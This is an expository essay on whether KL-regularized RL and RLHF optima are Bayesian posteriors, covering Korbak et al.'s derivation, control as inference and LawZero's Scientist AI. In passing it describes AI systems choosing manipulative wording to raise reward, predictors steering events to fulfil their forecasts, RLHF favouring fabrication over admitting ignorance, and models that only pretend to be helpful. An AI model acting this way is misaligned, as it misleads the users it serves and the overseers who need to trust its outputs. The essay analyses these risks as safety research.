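# Reward maximization as posterior matching, and whether posterior targets are independent of consequences

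## What do "maximizing reward" and "matching a posterior" mean?

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives numerical scores called rewards, and changes its behavior to increase them. In Bayesian inference, a system starts with a probability for each possibility and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives. The revised distribution is called the posterior. The two are mathematically connected, since several methods for training systems on reward have a Bayesian posterior as their optimum. This connection matters for AI safety because some researchers hope to build safe systems by training them to match a posterior, on the ground that such systems would not select answers for their consequences.

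### Policies, trajectories and expected reward

A reinforcement learning problem has an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which responds to them. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. In the cycle that Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes, the policy picks an action, the environment returns an observation, the agent updates its internal state, and the policy picks again. The whole sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*, usually written τ. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, writes its probability as a product, which begins:

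p(τ) = p(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × p(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

Here s stands for a state, a for an action and π for the policy. Training can change only the π factors. The remaining factors describe how the world responds, and actions have consequences through them.

A *reward function* r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. The standard objective is the expected total reward, meaning the sum of rewards along a trajectory, averaged over the trajectories that the policy produces:

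J(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Suppose a delivery system must choose between a motorway, which is clear on 80% of days, and a back road. The motorway earns 10 points when clear and nothing when jammed, while the back road always earns 7. The motorway's expected reward is 0.8 × 10 = 8. A policy that tosses a coin between the two roads earns 7.5 on average, and no mixture beats taking the motorway every time.

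For a language model, the trajectory is a text made of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the environment only adds each new token to the ones before it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) therefore works with whole texts x and a reward r(x). As in the road example, maximizing expected reward alone puts all the probability on the text with the highest reward. If several texts tie for the highest reward, any division of the probability among them is equally good.

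### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence has come in. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, state it in its usual form:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis H before seeing the data D. P(D | H) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The result, P(H | D), is the *posterior*. The denominator, the overall probability of the data, only rescales the posterior probabilities so that they sum to one across all the hypotheses.

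Mammography is a common illustration. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes a population in which 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test that detects 90% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 89 also test positive. So 9 of the 98 positive results are correct, and a woman who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having cancer. The evidence has raised her probability ninefold, but it is still low because the disease is rare.

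The two likelihoods in this example, 0.90 with cancer and 0.09 without, do not need to sum to one, because only their ratio, ten to one, affects the answer. The arithmetic of Bayes' rule therefore works with any non-negative scores, provided that at least one hypothesis with a positive prior has a positive score. The scores here are probabilities of an observation, but they could come from another source.

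### KL divergence and its two directions

Exact posteriors are usually too expensive to compute, so developers train a model to come close to one, and for that they need a measure of closeness. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the usual choice. For a trained model q and a target distribution p over the same outcomes, one version of it is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log[ q(x) / p(x) ],

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. It is the average of the logarithm of q(x)/p(x) over outcomes drawn from the model. KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, a fact on which the equivalence proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) depends.

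KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping p and q changes the result. D(q‖p), which averages over the model's own samples, is the *reverse* KL divergence. D(p‖q), which averages over the target's samples, is the *forward* one. A coin is enough to show the difference. Let the target be a fair coin, and let the model give heads some other probability. With natural logarithms, the two divergences are:

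| Model's probability of heads | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 1.00 | 0.69 | infinite |

The reverse divergence gives a model that never produces tails only a modest penalty, because it is averaged over the model's own samples, which include no tails. The forward divergence is averaged over flips of the fair coin, half of which are tails, so the penalty is infinite when the model gives tails zero probability. The fair coin minimizes both divergences, but they penalize errors differently, which matters whenever a model cannot match its target exactly. Korbak and colleagues point out that ordinary supervised training on a dataset minimizes a forward divergence, whereas the reinforcement learning method they analyze minimizes a reverse one.

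### The apparent contrast

Suppose a screening service uses an AI system to word the letter that goes out with a positive mammogram. A system that matches the posterior reports a probability of about 9%. That figure depends on how common the disease is and on the test's error rates, and it would be the same if nobody read the letter. Now suppose the service instead rewards the system for each follow-up appointment that a patient books. If 40% of women book after reading "about 9 in 100" and 80% book after reading "cancer is likely", the second wording has twice the expected reward, however accurate the test is. A reward maximizer of this kind chooses outputs by their consequences, whereas the posterior depends only on the prior and the data.

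In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) base a safety proposal on this contrast. Their alternative to AI agents, Scientist AI, would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals. They write that a reward-maximizing agent alters the real world to increase its reward, whereas their model has a fixed dataset and a fixed prior instead of an environment, and improves its score only by modifying its own parameters.

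Taken literally, that comparison is between a trained agent's behavior and a training algorithm's updates. Reinforcement learning algorithms also update only parameters, and when developers fine-tune a language model against an automated scorer, the whole loop can run inside a computer. The more telling difference is what the score measures, which may be agreement with data already collected or how good an output's results are. Bengio and colleagues anticipate part of this worry by asking whether their system might start to behave like an agent trained in a simulation. They reply that it keeps many hypotheses instead of settling on one best policy, that it answers all kinds of questions and not only those about how to reach a goal, and that it has no persistent memory of its interactions with the world.

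They also argue from the uniqueness of the posterior. If several answers scored equally well on the training objective, a hidden process inside the system could pick among them for its own purposes. Such ties can arise, for example, when a question assumes something of probability zero, because the formula for conditional probability then divides zero by zero and any answer fits. For consistent questions the posterior is a single number, so a perfectly trained system would have to give that number and could not substitute one that nudges its readers.

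### The puzzle

Some reward-maximizing objectives also have a unique optimum. In *KL-regularized* reinforcement learning, a common way to fine-tune language models, developers subtract from the expected reward a penalty proportional to the model's reverse KL divergence from its original distribution. Korbak and colleagues show that exactly one distribution maximizes this objective, and that it is a posterior with the original distribution as the prior and the exponentiated reward in place of the likelihood.

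If the method were applied to the screening letters, exactly one distribution over wordings would be optimal. It would have the form of a posterior, which is prior times likelihood, rescaled to sum to one. It would also shift probability from "about 9 in 100" to "cancer is likely", because the alarming letter fills more appointments. Having a single optimum rules out choosing between equally good answers, but that optimum can still push towards an outcome. So neither uniqueness nor the form of a posterior is enough to distinguish a disinterested predictor from a system that seeks reward.

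The answer matters most to LawZero, which Bengio describes in *Introducing LawZero* as a nonprofit that puts AI safety ahead of commercial imperatives. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, whose core component, the Predictor, takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that it is true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training the Predictor towards the posterior over such statements, given a fixed dataset. They call the intended result "disinterested", meaning that it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) compare it to the law of gravity, which pulls an apple down regardless of who is asleep under the tree.

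Bengio and colleagues at LawZero (2026) state that a posterior target is not enough in practice to guarantee a disinterested Predictor. They add a separate requirement that nothing in the training process, meaning the sequence of updates by which the Predictor approaches its target, may reward or select a Predictor for the consequences of deploying its answers. They also ask for a prior and a dataset that nobody has engineered to steer events. They note that a posterior can still be wrong if the data are thin or the prior is poor. They use "honesty" to mean only that no downstream aim has shaped the answer.

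### Predicting, preferring and training on consequences

The word "consequences" can enter a discussion of such systems in three ways, and arguments about them go astray when the three run together.

*Predicting consequences* is a matter of knowledge, so a posterior can supply an estimate such as that 80% of women will book after an alarming letter. A good predictor also has to forecast the effects of its own answers, because a forecast can change the event if people act on it. Fornasiere and colleagues warn that an estimator that ignores this risks systematic error. Their remedy is to ask during training what the probability of an event would be if the system answered with a given number.

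LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* shows how such forecasts could be used for safety. In its example, a user enters the claim that certain steps will yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor gives it a probability of 55%. Before showing that number to anyone, the surrounding software has the Predictor forecast a consequence of releasing it, namely the probability of harm. The forecast is 30%, which is far too high for a deadly toxin, so the software withholds the answer under a rule that people wrote and that is separate from the Predictor.

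*Preferring consequences* means favoring an output because of what it brings about. Bengio and colleagues (2025) define goal-directedness as breaking a symmetry by preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program that favors winning over losing has a goal in this sense. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's World Cup team who wants to be right about the result, so he predicts a defeat and then throws the match to make his forecast come true.

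LawZero also offers a looser definition, on which a system "cares" about consequences if they influence its outputs in any way. That is too broad to be useful here, because it would cover a Predictor asked how much harm its own answer would do, where a sound estimate has to vary with the harm. On the narrower definition used here, a system is *consequence-independent* if it does not favor an output because of what releasing that output brings about, however well it can forecast the result. Bengio and colleagues proposed a formal counterpart in 2026, *consequence-invariance*, which holds if answers stay the same when future outcomes that the prior does not distinguish are swapped.

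*Training on consequences* happens when the observed or forecast effects of a system's outputs help determine how its parameters change or which version of it is kept. Adjusting the letter-writing system according to recorded bookings is one example. Bengio and colleagues identify a less obvious one, in which developers choose between saved versions of a predictor by measuring their errors after deployment. A version whose forecasts had influenced events to match them would score well on this measure. The researchers do allow later observations to be added to the dataset for a future training run, where they are treated as evidence to explain rather than as a score for the predictor that influenced them.

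Any of these can occur without the others. Feedback from bookings could push the letter-writing system towards alarming wording even if it had no model of patients to forecast with. A language model that has learned only to continue human text has received no feedback from the world, yet Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that imitating people includes imitating their drives, such as self-preservation. We therefore cannot infer that a system lacks preferences from the absence of such feedback in its training, or that it has them from its skill at forecasting consequences.

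Does training a system to match a posterior always make it indifferent to the effects of its outputs, or only when the posterior's likelihood scores something other than those effects?

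## How can fine-tuning on human feedback be read as Bayesian conditioning?

The link between reward and posterior is easiest to prove for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to make a language model's replies more helpful or less offensive. In RLHF, the likelihood comes from a second model that imitates human judgments of text.

### The two stages

In the first stage, developers build an automated scorer. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes the usual procedure. Annotators see two replies to the same conversation and pick the better one, and a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives each reply x a single number r(x), and training adjusts these numbers to fit the rule

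P(annotators prefer x₁ to x₂) = σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If one reply scores a point more than another, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers it is 73%. A two-point lead raises that to 88%. Only differences count, so adding five points to every reply to a prompt would leave the predictions as they were.

The scores summarize the opinions of annotators who often disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known RLHF projects in which annotators agreed only 68% of the time in one and 72% in the other.

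In the second stage, the language model writes replies to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores minus the KL penalty for drifting from the original model. The reward model and the original model stay frozen. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models that developers estimate the penalty by computing the log-probability of each reply under the language model being trained and under the original model, then taking the difference.

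The original model has usually had some training as an assistant already. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), for example, it is the model produced by supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The reward can also come from an automatic check instead of from people. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same objective to rewards of this kind, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

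### From expected reward to a posterior

Fix one prompt. Let π₀ be the original model, π the model in training, and x a complete reply. With a temperature β greater than zero, the objective is

J(π) = E[ r(x) ] − β D(π‖π₀),

where the average runs over replies drawn from π. Writing out the KL divergence as an average over the same replies gives

J(π) = E[ r(x) − β log( π(x) / π₀(x) ) ].

Taking −β outside the average gives

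J(π) = −β E[ log( π(x) / π₀(x) ) − r(x)/β ].

Since r(x)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(x)/β), the two terms combine into one:

J(π) = −β E[ log( π(x) / ( π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) ) ) ].

The denominator is prior times exponentiated reward. It does not yet sum to one, so let Z be its sum over all replies, and let p\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z. Replacing the denominator with Z × p\*(x) and moving Z out of the average leaves

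J(π) = β log Z − β D(π‖p\*).

Z depends on the original model, the reward and β, but not on π. Training can therefore raise J only by lowering the reverse KL divergence from π to p\*, the reward-tilted posterior. That divergence is at its minimum of zero only when π equals p\*, so p\* is the only distribution that maximizes J, with a maximum of β log Z.

The KL term also means that when two replies have the same score, the optimal model keeps the ratio between their probabilities that the original model had.

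The optimal distribution p\* is unique, but different network weights can produce it. If a network cannot represent p\* exactly, the best it can do is minimize the reverse KL divergence to p\*, which is variational inference, and several approximations may tie for closest.

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because the sum covers every possible text, but the identity is still useful for comparing models. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that, because the constant is fixed, a higher penalized reward means a smaller divergence from the optimum. If two models trained on the same objective with β = 1 differ by 0.2 in J, the one with the higher J has a divergence from p\* that is 0.2 smaller, even though neither divergence is known.

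To make p\* a posterior in the strict sense, Korbak and colleagues introduce an artificial yes/no "optimality variable" whose probability of "yes" for a text x is the exponentiated reward. Since a probability cannot exceed one, rewards must be zero or less. Subtracting the highest reward from every reward achieves this without changing p\*, because the constant cancels when dividing by Z. Bayes' rule then gives p\* as the distribution of texts given "yes".

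In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. The likelihood is then the probability that the text is inoffensive, and p\* is the original model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Most rewards can't be read as log-probabilities in this way, so *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* calls the exponentiated reward a pseudo-likelihood and the result a generalized Bayesian update.

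Rewards learned from pairwise comparisons have a concrete meaning at β = 1. If the reward model predicts that annotators prefer one reply to another by three to one, the ratio of their exponentiated rewards is also three, so the update triples the odds of the preferred reply over the other. Lowering the temperature β makes the same preference count as much stronger evidence. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, as if the three-to-one evidence had arrived ten separate times.

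### Three replies

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a carpet. The original model gives a vague reply (A) half the time, a short useful tip (B) 30% of the time, and full instructions (C) 20% of the time. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

At β = 1, the exponentiated rewards are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to Z = 2.79. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Other temperatures give other targets:

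| β | A: vague reply | B: short tip | C: full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Computing the objective at β = 1 gives the target a score of log 2.79, or 1.03. The original model has no penalty, so it scores its expected reward, 0.70. A model that always gives full instructions, the best reply, gets a reward of 2 but a penalty of log 5, about 1.61. It scores only 0.39, which is worse than not fine-tuning at all. At β = 0.5 the penalty halves, and this model scores 1.20, well above the original's 0.70 and not far below the new target's 1.31.

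As β grows, exp(r(x)/β) approaches 1 for every reply, and the target approaches the prior. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the reply with the highest reward among those the original model could produce. A reply with zero probability under the original model keeps zero probability for any finite reward, because the target multiplies the prior probability by exp(r(x)/β).

When the reward is pass/fail, the update removes the texts that fail and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never curse. The target is π₀(x) b(x) / Z, where b(x) is 1 for a text without curses and 0 otherwise, and Z is the share of the original model's texts that pass. Of all the distributions that give texts with curses zero probability, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original.

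This filter corresponds to a reward of zero for passing and minus infinity for failing, so the temperature β makes no difference. If a developer instead gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the target matches the filter only as β approaches zero. For example, if the original model solves a math problem in 10% of its attempts, the target under the 1-or-0 reward solves it 45% of the time at β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1.

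### The argument that fine-tuning is inference

Korbak and colleagues use the equivalence to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They first point out that plain reward maximization tends to put all the probability on a single best text. More thorough exploration would not prevent this, because the collapsed model is the true optimum. A perfect reward would not prevent it either, and few people would want a model that writes only one text, even if that text really were the best.

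They acknowledge that a user may want only the single best translation or summary. But they argue that a full distribution is still valuable, because it measures uncertainty and because the most probable output is often poor.

Korbak and colleagues explain that the KL term turns a reward problem into an inference problem. The penalty can also be folded into the reward, giving r(x) + β log π₀(x) − β log π(x), so that the objective looks like ordinary reinforcement learning. But as Korbak later notes, this reward contains π and so changes whenever the model does, whereas the reward in the standard problem does not depend on the policy.

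In the carpet example with β = 1, the adjusted rewards are 0, 1 and 2 before training. As the model gives full instructions more often, their adjusted reward falls, and as it gives the vague reply less often, that reply's adjusted reward rises. At the target all three equal 1.03, so shifting probability from one reply to another brings no gain.

The Bayesian reading also separates *modeling*, choosing a target distribution, from *inference*, producing samples from it. The target may not capture what people want, or the trained model may not match the target, and these problems need different fixes. Training is only one way to do inference. Rejection sampling draws texts from the original model and discards those that fail an acceptance test, and other methods adjust word probabilities during generation. A developer could use a slow method to sample from a proposed target and read the results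 before training a model to match it.

Finally, Korbak and colleagues attribute the success of KL-regularized fine-tuning to divergence minimization. They argue that maximizing reward without minimizing divergence leads to degenerate text, but that minimizing divergence works well without reward maximization. Their evidence for the second claim is generative distributional control, which gets comparable results by minimizing a forward KL divergence. This method is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, because a forward divergence averages over samples from the target.

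More recent practice has weakened the first half of this argument. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several projects that got better performance without a KL penalty. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 omit it. He adds that automatically checked rewards are much harder to over-optimize than reward models, which may explain why the penalty matters less there. Still, when his own group trained an agent to use a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and the group left it out.

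The identity does not cover these penalty-free systems, because it requires dividing by β. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find solutions close to the original model even without a penalty. However, this is an observed tendency of training and does not make the optimum a posterior.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little help in choosing settings such as β. It also does not yet explain why, during RLHF, expected reward has been found to rise roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. Part of that pattern follows from the formula for p\*. If the rewards of the original model's texts follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the target with divergence D from the original has an expected reward exactly s√(2D) above the original's. But the observation concerns models partway through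 training, which are not guaranteed to lie on the curve of optimal targets.

### An aid to training, or part of the goal?

On the Alignment Forum, an AI safety discussion site, some commenters questioned the special status this argument gives to the original distribution. They said that a model with beliefs about which output is best should usually give that output, not a random one. Someone who wants variety can put it in the reward, for instance by scoring each new attempt on whether it solves the problem given that the earlier attempts failed. On this view, staying close to web text only helps with training, because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to remain accurate on what it writes.

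Defenders of the Bayesian reading answered that people may never give reliable feedback on hard questions, and that staying near human text would then guard against errors in the reward. They added that developers who want a decision-maker may have no lasting use for the original distribution. For developers who want a predictor, however, the penalty is principled because it lets them treat the feedback as selecting one of the predictor's conditional distributions. The algebra is the same in both cases, so it cannot settle which developers are right about the purpose of fine-tuning.

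A different dispute concerns imperfect rewards. In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, Buck (2022) wrote that RLHF seemed to him no worse than filtering a model's outputs. A commenter, davidad, disagreed, arguing that human raters prefer fabrications that look well reasoned to "I don't know". In his view, ordinary text that sounds well reasoned also tends to be coherent and accurate, and filtering preserves that correlation, while reinforcement learning puts pressure on the model to break it.

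Buck replied that, with a KL penalty, the optimum is just the original distribution reweighted towards answers the overseer likes, and that he saw no general reason for this to do more harm than picking the best of several samples. Another commenter, LawrenceC, agreed, provided the scorer doesn't hugely overrate any text. In LawrenceC's example of such an error, a million ordinary sentences have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence has a reward of 100,000. If all are equally probable at first, keeping only those with rewards above 99 leaves about 10,000 ordinary sentences and the adversarial one, which then has a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

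Exponentiating the reward gives a much worse result. At β = 5,000, the adversarial sentence gets more than 99% of the probability. At β = 10,000, its share falls to about 2%, but the reward then barely distinguishes between ordinary sentences, and the best is only 1% more probable than the worst. No temperature both suppresses the error and makes good use of the remaining scores. Capping all rewards at 100 would remove the problem.

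The contrast in this example comes from the shape of the likelihood. With a pass/fail reward for scoring above 99, KL-regularized reinforcement learning has the same optimum as the filter, and LawrenceC pointed out that conditioning on a high proxy score then has the same problem as maximizing it. For example, suppose a model fabricates an answer half the time and otherwise admits ignorance, and raters approve 80% of the fabrications but only 20% of the admissions. Exact Bayesian conditioning on approval raises the share of fabrications from 50% to 80%.

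The commenter Sam Marks offered a case in which filtering does better than reinforcement learning. His imaginary model mixes three components. One produces outputs that are both true and persuasive, one adds only truth, and one adds only persuasiveness. Filtering for the more persuasive outputs also raises their average truth. Reinforcement learning that can adjust only the mixture may instead give all the weight to the component that adds only persuasiveness, which reduces the average truth score to zero. Marks attributed the difference to such a model's inability to represent the reward-tilted posterior. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of inference. Marks doubted that it had much to do with the failures people see in RLHF.

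Buck concluded that the way the overseer's scores vary with the outputs' true value determines which method does worse at a given score. That seems right, and it means calling the result a posterior does not protect against a faulty reward.

### Which condition has the reward imposed?

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider how to use language models safely as predictors of what would appear in the world under stated conditions. A prompt is one way to state a condition. RLHF might be another, if the fine-tuned model remains a predictor and does not become an agent that pursues reward. They consider it plausible but uncertain that the model remains a predictor. Even if it does, they argue, developers may not know which condition they have imposed.

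In their example, a model fine-tuned with a reward for helpfulness might behave as though conditioned on "This is a very helpful AI" or, equally, on "This is an AI pretending to be helpful", because both are consistent with high scores in training.

Bayes' rule shows why more reward would not distinguish a sincere assistant from a pretender. Suppose the original model gives the sincere assistant nine times the probability of the pretender as the source of helpful replies. If the two would write the same replies to every training prompt, the likelihood is the same for both, and the ratio stays at nine to one at any temperature. On a new prompt where they would act differently, the pretender's behavior would still have a 10% chance of appearing. The uniqueness of p\* does not rule out either explanation, because it fixes only the distribution of replies to the scored prompts, and both explanations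 agree with that distribution.

Some rewards correspond to a clear condition. Hubinger and colleagues mention a reward of 1 when a cat is in a camera's view and 0 otherwise. Maximizing this reward amounts to conditioning on a cat being there. A reward for scenes that people find beautiful is harder to interpret. The model could end up conditioning on beauty, on one particular rater's tastes, or on a person trying to win that rater's approval.

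They suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some definite property, and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. At β = 1, the likelihood is then the probability the person gave, so the odds of a text rated 0.9 over one rated 0.3 triple. If people can't be asked for probabilities, they recommend a bounded reward, which limits how far the update can go. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 1, the odds between two texts can change by a factor of at most 2.72. These measures make the condition easier to state, but they cannot distinguish a sincere assistant from one that is pretending if their texts earn the same ratings.

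### One prompt, one finished text, a fixed scorer

The derivation treats each prompt separately, with its own Z and target. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) sets up the problem this way, with unrelated reward functions for different prompts, each depending on the whole response. In an actual network, all prompts share weights, so an update that improves the match on one prompt can worsen it on another.

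The scorer must also stay the same throughout training. If developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model halfway through, p\* changes. The target also changes with β, which the first project to apply RLHF to language models adjusted during training. According to Lambert, it raised β when the KL divergence was above a chosen level and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per update. Current recipes that keep the penalty tend to use a small constant β. A fixed scorer makes the target well defined, but whether the target is also independent of consequences depends on what the scorer rewards.

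*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that the algorithms in use only approximate the objective, so p\* is the optimum of an idealized problem. Trained models can differ from it, for example by losing more variety than the formula predicts.

Finally, x must be a finished text that the model wrote by itself. When a model searches the web or talks with a person, some of the sequence comes from outside the model. Multiplying the probability of the whole sequence by exp(r(x)/β) would then also raise the probability of search results and human replies that happen to lead to high reward, which a policy can't do by changing only its own outputs.

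## What happens to the equivalence when outcomes depend on chance?

A robot or a web-browsing agent controls its own actions but not how its environment responds. If each action has only one possible result, the optimum of reward maximization with a KL or entropy term is still an exact posterior. If results depend on chance, exact conditioning changes the actions but also makes lucky outcomes more probable, so a policy that copies those actions takes bad gambles.

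### Control as inference

The general theory, *control as inference*, treats choosing actions as inferring what probably happened, given that everything went well. Todorov, Kappen, Toussaint and Ziebart developed versions of it under names such as KL control and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and Levine unified them in his 2018 tutorial.

For a language model, one optimality variable covered a whole text. Levine attaches one to each time step t:

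P(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t))

Rewards again have to be zero or less, and the temperature β is 1 unless stated otherwise. Before any conditioning, every action is equally probable in every state. This loses no generality, because a different prior over actions can go into the reward. Conditioning on "yes" at every step gives a posterior over trajectories, which is proportional to

p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × p(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × … × exp( r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … ).

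The first factors measure how readily the environment produces the trajectory, and the last measures how much reward it earns.

An agent needs a policy, not a distribution over whole trajectories, and Levine derives one by working backwards from the last step. Let m(s, a) be the probability that all the remaining steps are optimal if the agent takes action a in state s. Let m(s) be the average of m(s, a) over actions drawn from the prior p(a | s). Bayes' rule then gives

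π(a | s) = p(a | s) × m(s, a) / m(s).

The logarithms of these backward messages, Q(s, a) = log m(s, a) and V(s) = log m(s), correspond to the value functions of ordinary reinforcement learning, which measure expected future reward. Researchers call them *soft* value functions, because V(s) lies between the average and the maximum of the Q-values. It moves towards the maximum as rewards grow relative to the temperature.

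### When every action has a certain result

Suppose a robot can enter a building through a left or a right door, and each door leads to a room with two exits. One exit from the left room has a reward of −10, and the other three exits have a reward of 0. The posterior gives each of the three routes with a total reward of 0 almost exactly a third of the probability.

The backward calculation gives the same answer. The left room's message is about 0.5, because only one of its exits is good, and the right room's message is 1, so the policy takes the right door two-thirds of the time. A robot that follows this policy reproduces the posterior over routes exactly, because each door always leads to the same room.

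A plain reward maximizer would be indifferent between the doors, since it could always use the good exit on the left. The preference for the right door comes from an additional term in the objective. With certain results, the environment's factors cancel when we compare the policy's trajectories with the posterior. Minimizing the reverse KL divergence between them then amounts to maximizing

E[ Σ ( r(s_t, a_t) + H(π(· | s_t)) ) ],

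where the sum runs over time steps and H is the *entropy* of the policy, the average of −log π(a | s). Entropy is zero if the policy always picks the same action and highest if it picks all actions equally often.

This is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. A policy's entropy is a constant minus its KL divergence from the uniform policy, so the objective is KL-regularized reward with a uniform prior. The divergence from the posterior can reach zero, so the equivalence is exact. Ordinary text generation also fits this case, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text.

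### How exact conditioning changes the odds

If the next state s′ depends on chance, the message for an action has to average over the possible next states. In logarithms, this gives the backup equation for exact conditioning:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[ exp V(s′) ]

Levine points out that a single excellent outcome can dominate this average, even if terrible outcomes are much more likely.

Suppose a safe action has a reward of −1, while a risky one has a 0.1 probability of a reward of 0 and a 0.9 probability of −10. The risky action's expected reward is −9. But its probability of being "optimal" is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.100, compared with e⁻¹, or 0.368, for the safe action. If both actions have equal prior probability, exact conditioning gives the risky one a probability of 0.100 / (0.100 + 0.368), or 21%.

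The posterior also changes the odds of the gamble itself. Bayes' rule gives

p(s′ | s, a, O = 1) = p(s′ | s, a) × exp V(s′) / E[ exp V(s′) ],

which puts the risky action's chance of success at 0.1 / 0.10004, or 99.96%. In reality, the gamble still fails nine times out of ten.

The arithmetic is right, but it is the wrong calculation for someone choosing what to do. Many people who became millionaires overnight had bought a lottery ticket, and that is no reason to buy one. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) calls this problem "optimistic inference". Levine interprets the exact posterior as suited to an agent that can steer the environment as well as its own actions, with a penalty for departing from the environment's true probabilities.

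Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, identify the objective that the exact posterior's policy optimizes. They replace the KL divergence with a broader family of divergences with an adjustable parameter η, and prove that the objective penalizes variable outcomes when η is positive and favors them when it is negative. As η approaches zero, the objective becomes the maximum-entropy one. As η approaches −1, the optimal policy becomes that of the exact posterior.

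In the example, the gamble counts as a sure reward of −9.9 at η = 1, −9 when η is near 0, −4.5 at η = −0.5 and −2.3 as η approaches −1. Ito and Kashima also prove that every η gives the same optimal policy in a deterministic environment, so the problem does not appear there.

### Holding the environment fixed

Levine's remedy is to search only among trajectory distributions that keep the environment's true probabilities, so that nothing but the policy can change. This is a case of *structured variational inference*, in which the approximating distribution has a prescribed structure. The backup equation becomes

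Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ].

It averages the values of the next states instead of their exponentials. The risky action now has a Q-value of −9 and the safe action has one of −1, so the policy takes the risky action about 0.03% of the time.

The temperature makes the contrast sharper:

| β | Risky action, exact conditioning | Success if risky, according to the exact posterior | Risky action, fixed dynamics |
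|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 23% | 31% |
| 1 | 21% | 99.96% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 42% | over 99.99% | 0.00001% |
| 0.1 | 99.95% | over 99.99% | practically 0 |

Lowering β brings the policy closer to maximizing expected reward when the dynamics are held fixed. Under exact conditioning, it instead brings the policy closer to maximizing the best possible reward, so the agent gambles almost every time at β = 0.1.

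The fixed-dynamics answer only approximates the posterior. As in the language-model case, the penalized reward equals β log Z minus β times the divergence from the posterior. But no policy can bring that divergence to zero, because the gamble fails nine times out of ten under every policy. At β = 1, the cautious policy achieves the smallest possible divergence, 0.24. A policy that gambles 21% of the time, as the posterior does, has a divergence of 1.43. Its action probabilities match the posterior's exactly, but its trajectories are much further from the posterior's than the cautious policy's are, because its gambles succeed far less often than those in the posterior.

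The improvement comes from holding the dynamics fixed, not from approximation itself. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) considers an approximation that leaves the transition probabilities free, and finds that the optimal ones still shift probability towards high-value states.
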